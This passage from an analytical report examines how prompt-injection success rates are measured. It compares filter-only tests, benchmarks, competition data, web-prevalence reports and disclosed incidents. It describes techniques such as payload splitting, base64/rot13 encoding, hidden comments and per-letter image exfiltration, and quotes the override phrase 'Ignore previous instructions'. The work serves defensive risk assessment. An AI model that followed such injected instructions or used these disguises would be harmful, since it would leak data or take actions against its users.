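| The action takes effect | 54 | 5.4% |
| Someone suffers a loss | 18 | 1.8% |

With the same disguise, model and filter, a tester could correctly report a success rate as high as 90% or as low as 1.8%, a 50-fold difference.

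Marker phrases are safe to use in tests, but they measure whether a model follows a harmless request, which can overstate the risk. In Rashidi's template tests, all three OpenAI models printed the marker far more often than they revealed the secret. Tests can also understate the risk. Claude resisted Watson and colleagues' overrides but accepted many of their false values.

### What does a 52% success rate for payload splitting mean?

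*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) compared ten kinds of prompt injection, using 25 prompts of each. The target was a simulated email assistant with either no filter or one of three increasingly strict filters. The first filter looked for known phrases. The second also looked for signs of role-play, encoding and changes of topic, and the third added checks for tasks unrelated to email, manipulative language and fictional framing.

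Payload splitting succeeded 64% of the time against the first filter and 52% against each of the other two. Against the strictest filter, only obfuscation did better, at 76%. Wang puts encodings, look-alike characters and leetspeak in that category and counts splitting separately.

But the study counts an attack as successful if it passes the filter, so the 52% means that 13 of 25 prompts would have reached a model. The target was a set of rules, so the study didn't test whether a model would join the fragments and follow the instructions. With no filter, all ten kinds of attack scored 100% by definition. If, for example, a real model assembled 60% of the split prompts that passed, followed 20% of those and completed half the actions, the success rate would fall from 52% to 3.1%.

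The results are odd even as a measure of filters. Wang describes each filter as the previous one with more checks added, so a stricter filter should never pass a prompt that a weaker one blocks. Yet the number of obfuscated prompts that passed rose from 18 with the second filter to 19 with the third. Wang attributes this to the third filter's reliance on understanding the text, since it can't read encoded text. That would explain why the added checks caught nothing, but not why an extra prompt got through.

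The rates for combined attacks are even further from a measurement. Wang calculated them with the formula

combined rate = A + B − A × B + bonus

where A and B are the pass rates of the separate attacks and the bonus is an assumed 4 to 14 percentage points. For obfuscation with payload splitting, the first part gives 0.76 + 0.52 − 0.76 × 0.52, or 88.5%. The reported rate is 93.9%, so the bonus added about five points.

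Without the bonus, the formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent attempts passes. But a combined attack is a single text, and a filter that blocks a text for any one suspicious feature would have to miss both disguises. If it missed each independently, the pass rate would be 0.76 × 0.52, or 39.5%. The true rate could also lie between 39.5% and 93.9%, for example if encoding the whole text hid the signs of splitting. That range is too wide to leave to an assumption, and only a test of real combined prompts could determine the rate.

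Wang also reports results for models of different strengths. The rates for the strongest models (76% for obfuscation, 24% for direct overrides and 12% for role-play) are exactly the pass rates of the strictest filter. The study used no live model, so these figures shouldn't count as evidence about how GPT-4 or any other model behaves.

### Can an attack succeed and still achieve little?

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that common scoring methods overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Its own method scores a refusal as zero and otherwise rates how specific and convincing the answer is. The paper also found that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable.

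*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Nikolić and colleagues, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless subjects such as maths, then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers. All the jailbreaks overcame the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

A puzzle attack could also make the model perform worse, because the model has to solve the puzzle and carry out the request in one go. A marker-phrase test can't detect this, since printing "blue teapot" takes no skill once the model has recovered the words. A real attack might need an agent to find a file, copy the right part and send it to an exact address. If an agent gets each of five steps right 80% of the time, it completes all five only 33% of the time (0.8^5).

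### Do benchmarks contain the attacks that people use?

Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack texts from 20 public datasets and labelled 8,663 templates. A template is an attack text with the payload replaced by a placeholder where possible. Of the templates, 4,663 came from 13 benchmarks and the other 4,000 were sampled from LLMail-Inject, where people attacking an email assistant could revise their messages after seeing them fail. The assistant's defences included classifiers, spotlighting and a language model acting as a judge.

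Their obfuscation class covers any technique that changes the form of an instruction but keeps its meaning. It contains eight techniques, including fragmentation (their name for payload splitting), encoding, translation, rewording and burying text in noise. The table shows how many of each source's templates used at least one of the eight.

| Source | Templates labelled | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
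| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 0% |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 0% |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 5% |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 8% |
| PIArena | 495 | 15% |
| CyberSecEval 2 and 3 | 154 | 18% |
| All 13 benchmarks | 4,663 | 5% |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 69% |

The 8% for AgentDojo comes from templates that write the instruction as arguments for a tool, without splitting or puzzles. A model's score on AgentDojo's own templates is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a split payload, although several researchers have added other attacks to the benchmark.

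Labelling errors can't explain the gap between 5% in the benchmarks and 69% in LLMail-Inject. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels, and the first author independently labelled 300 templates to check them. Correcting for the disagreements changes the shares to 4.6% and 63.2%. The choice of benchmarks matters more, because Agent Security Bench supplies 43% of the benchmark templates and has almost no obfuscation. Without it, the benchmark share would be about 9%, still far below LLMail-Inject's.

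One likely reason for the difference is that the competitors faced filters, whereas a benchmark author who tests undefended models has little reason to disguise the attacks. But this evidence comes from one competition about one email assistant. The sample also overrepresents the more successful attacks, because it includes only the earlier submissions from the first phase, plus every submission from that phase that triggered the assistant's email function.

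These figures mean that fragmentation appears in at most about 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the LLMail-Inject sample, and it could be far rarer in both. The researchers released a label for every technique, so others could count fragmentation separately. That count would be less reliable than the class totals, because the automatic labels and the first author's labels agreed on the complete set of techniques for only 56% of the checked templates.

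Word puzzles are even harder to count because this classification puts them in different classes. Scrambled letters count as encoding, puzzles that bury the request in complexity count as overload, and games with a winning condition count as fictional situations. Replacing the payload with a placeholder could also hide an anagram if the surrounding text didn't mention it.

The competitors also combined methods more often. Only 4% of the LLMail-Inject templates used a single class of technique, compared with 38% of the benchmark templates. Of the competitors' templates, 76% imitated trusted labels and 67% gave the assistant a reason to comply, such as a claim of authority. A test of splitting alone could therefore miss the effect of putting the fragments inside a fake system message and adding a reason to join them.

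### Why did only 2% of competition entries succeed?

Damianakis and Psounis also counted how many distinct entries achieved their goal in two competitions, LLMail-Inject and one that challenged people to extract a secret from a defended model.

| Competition | Distinct entries | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject | 148,514 | 2,027 | 1.4% |
| Secret extraction | 47,682 | 2,354 | 4.9% |
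| Both | 196,196 | 4,381 | 2.2% |

Most of the entries behind the 2.2% figure were steps in a search, so it doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who finds a working message can stop searching and send it to many targets. In the HackAPrompt data, for example, the prompts people chose to submit succeeded far more often than their practice attempts.

Removing duplicates also changes the success rate. In the secret-extraction competition, 131,637 entries contained 47,682 distinct texts. The success rate across all entries was above 4.9% if people mostly repeated what worked, and below it if they mostly repeated failures. Neither rate shows whether obfuscated entries did better than plain ones. The 69% figure describes what competitors tried, and they may have tried disguises because the defences were stopping plain entries.

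### How often do split instructions appear on real websites?

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts payload splitting at 1.8% of the methods that attackers on the web used to get injections past safeguards. Social engineering, such as false claims of authority, made up 85.2%, and text that imitated data formats such as JSON made up 7.0%. The published breakdown has no category for word puzzles.

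The 1.8% may not include any case in which a model had to reconstruct an instruction. Unit 42 describes payload splitting as breaking a command across several HTML elements. Text extraction can join the pieces before the model reads them, as with the earlier "blue teapot" page.

The report's main example, a scam page advertising "military glasses", contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an automated reviewer approve the advert. Some were split across elements, while others used base64, invisible characters, several languages or plain text in a hidden part of the page. The attacker was apparently trying many methods in the hope that one would work. A few pages like this could account for much of a rare method's share, although about three-quarters of the pages had only one injection.

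Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed advert checker. It rates severity by what the attacker intended, because defenders rarely see which injections succeed. A page that contains an instruction for an AI system to delete its database is therefore rated critical, even if no system with a database ever reads it.

Forcepoint, another security company, found ten injections on live sites by searching for four phrases, such as "Ignore previous instructions". Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes hidden text, fake system messages and misleading metadata, but no split instructions or puzzles. It gives no example of an agent that carried out one of the requests. One of the ten sites, which tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, is also in Unit 42's report, so the two sets of examples can't simply be added together.

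A phrase search is badly suited to measuring disguises, because an attacker who splits or scrambles a phrase does so to stop software from finding it. The effect can be large. Suppose that 20% of the injections on the web are disguised, and that a search finds half of the plain ones but only 2% of the disguised ones. The share of disguised injections among those it finds would be

(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 1%

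The researchers would report 1% when the true share was 20%. The search by Khodayari and colleagues had the same limitation, even though it used thousands of phrases. It would help to also search for reconstruction cues, because they are usually readable. Pages that repeat an injection in plain form, as the scam page did, are also easy to find. These searches would still miss a page whose only injection is well disguised.

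Google measured a 32% increase in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Damianakis and Psounis. This suggests attackers are becoming more interested, but a percentage increase doesn't show how common the injections are, how many are disguised or whether any work.

### What did the known incidents use?

Damianakis and Psounis also classified 13 named incidents that security researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026, in products such as Slack, Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT's Atlas browser. These incidents are better evidence of what can work than text found on a web page, because researchers demonstrated the attacks on real products.

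Only one incident used obfuscation in the main version of the attack. In October 2024, the security company HiddenLayer took over an agent running on Claude's computer-use feature with a PDF containing a command encoded in base64 and rot13, along with directions for decoding it. In a second incident, involving GitHub Copilot, a variant of the attack used invisible characters. Neither incident used a split instruction or a word puzzle.

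Most of the attacks relied on how the text reached the model. Attackers hid ordinary instructions in comments that people couldn't see on the page, or used an approved web address to send data out. EchoLeak, the Copilot vulnerability mentioned earlier, got past a classifier without any encoding. Its email addressed the human recipient, never mentioned AI, and made its instructions look like routine steps, so the attacker didn't need an anagram to evade the filter.

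One incident, the CamoLeak attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, did involve splitting, but the attacker split the stolen data rather than the instructions. The attacker used a hidden comment to instruct the assistant to answer with one image per letter of the data. Each image had its own address, so the data leaked one character at a time. A filter that checked only for split instructions in the input would have missed this.

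Thirteen incidents can't rule out split instructions as a real threat. Even if they were a random sample, finding no split instructions among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 21%. They aren't random, since they lean towards systems connected to tools and include only attacks that someone found and published. They do show that attackers have had simpler options. If developers block those with better filters, disguises could become more common, as the LLMail-Inject sample suggests.

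### How do exposure and damage change the risk?

The expected loss from an attack over a period is

expected loss = hostile texts read × success rate × average loss per success

Exposure, the first factor, is the number of texts the system reads while it has the access the attacker needs. The hypothetical agents in this table show why a success rate can't rank systems by risk.

| Agent's job | Hostile texts per year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
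|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise web pages | 1,000 | 10% | $1 | $100 |
| Issue small refunds | 200 | 2% | $50 | $200 |
| Pay suppliers | 10 | 1% | $100,000 | $10,000 |

Attacks on the payment agent have the lowest success rate but by far the highest expected loss. In about nine years out of ten there would be no loss, so a clean record would be poor evidence that the agent was safe. If splitting doubled the success rate to 2%, the expected loss would rise by $10,000, compared with only $900 if splitting meant that every injection against the summariser succeeded.

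Exposure is hard to estimate because it depends on the attacker's choices. Khodayari and colleagues found roughly eight injections per million pages and a 3.9% success rate on plain text. At those rates, an agent that read a million random pages would follow about 0.3 injections on average, and most of those injections would do little harm. But an attacker who knows an assistant's email address can send it a thousand messages in a day, and the assistant's exposure then doesn't depend on how common injections are on the open web.

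An attack split across two documents is less likely to reach an agent in full, because the agent has to read both in the same session. A laboratory test that supplies both documents measures how often the attack succeeds once the agent has both parts.

The losses are also correlated, because many companies may build assistants on the same model, and a message that works on one assistant may work on the others. The formula still gives the average loss, but actual losses could be close to zero for years and then come all at once.

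### Which test choices overstate risk, and which understate it?

Many tests overstate success in some ways and understate it in others, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. AttackEval overstates success by leaving out the model, but it also understates it by using fixed prompts, which an attacker could improve. The table gives the usual direction of each error when a test is used to estimate the success rate in a particular deployment.

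| Test choice | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Count a text that passes the filter as a success | Overstates | The model may fail to assemble the instruction or may ignore it |
| Use a marker phrase to stand for a harmful action | Often overstates | Models may follow harmless requests more readily, though a believable false value can work better than either |
| Count attempted actions | Overstates | Permissions, errors or a person may stop the action |
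| Have the user ask the model to solve the puzzle | Overstates for indirect injection | A model that finds a puzzle in a document may never start solving it |
| Leave out the deployment's filter | Overstates, especially for plain text | Some texts would never reach the model, though disguised ones lose less from filtering |
| Report the best result of a long search | Overstates for a single message | It measures what a persistent attacker can find, not what one attempt achieves |
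| Let the attacker practise on an exact copy of the agent | Overstates for most outsiders | They may not know the system's instructions or see its tool calls |
| Use only fixed attacks | Understates | Attackers can revise what fails, which made a large difference for split fragments |
| Use only complete, readable instructions | Understates for some models | A model may refuse a plain instruction and follow the same one after reconstructing it |
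| Put the fragments in a very short document | Understates for split instructions | Some split attacks worked only with filler text around them |
| Test an older model | Either | A newer model may be warier but also better at solving the puzzle |
| Count distinct competition entries | Understates for a finished attack | Most entries are failed drafts that an attacker would discard |
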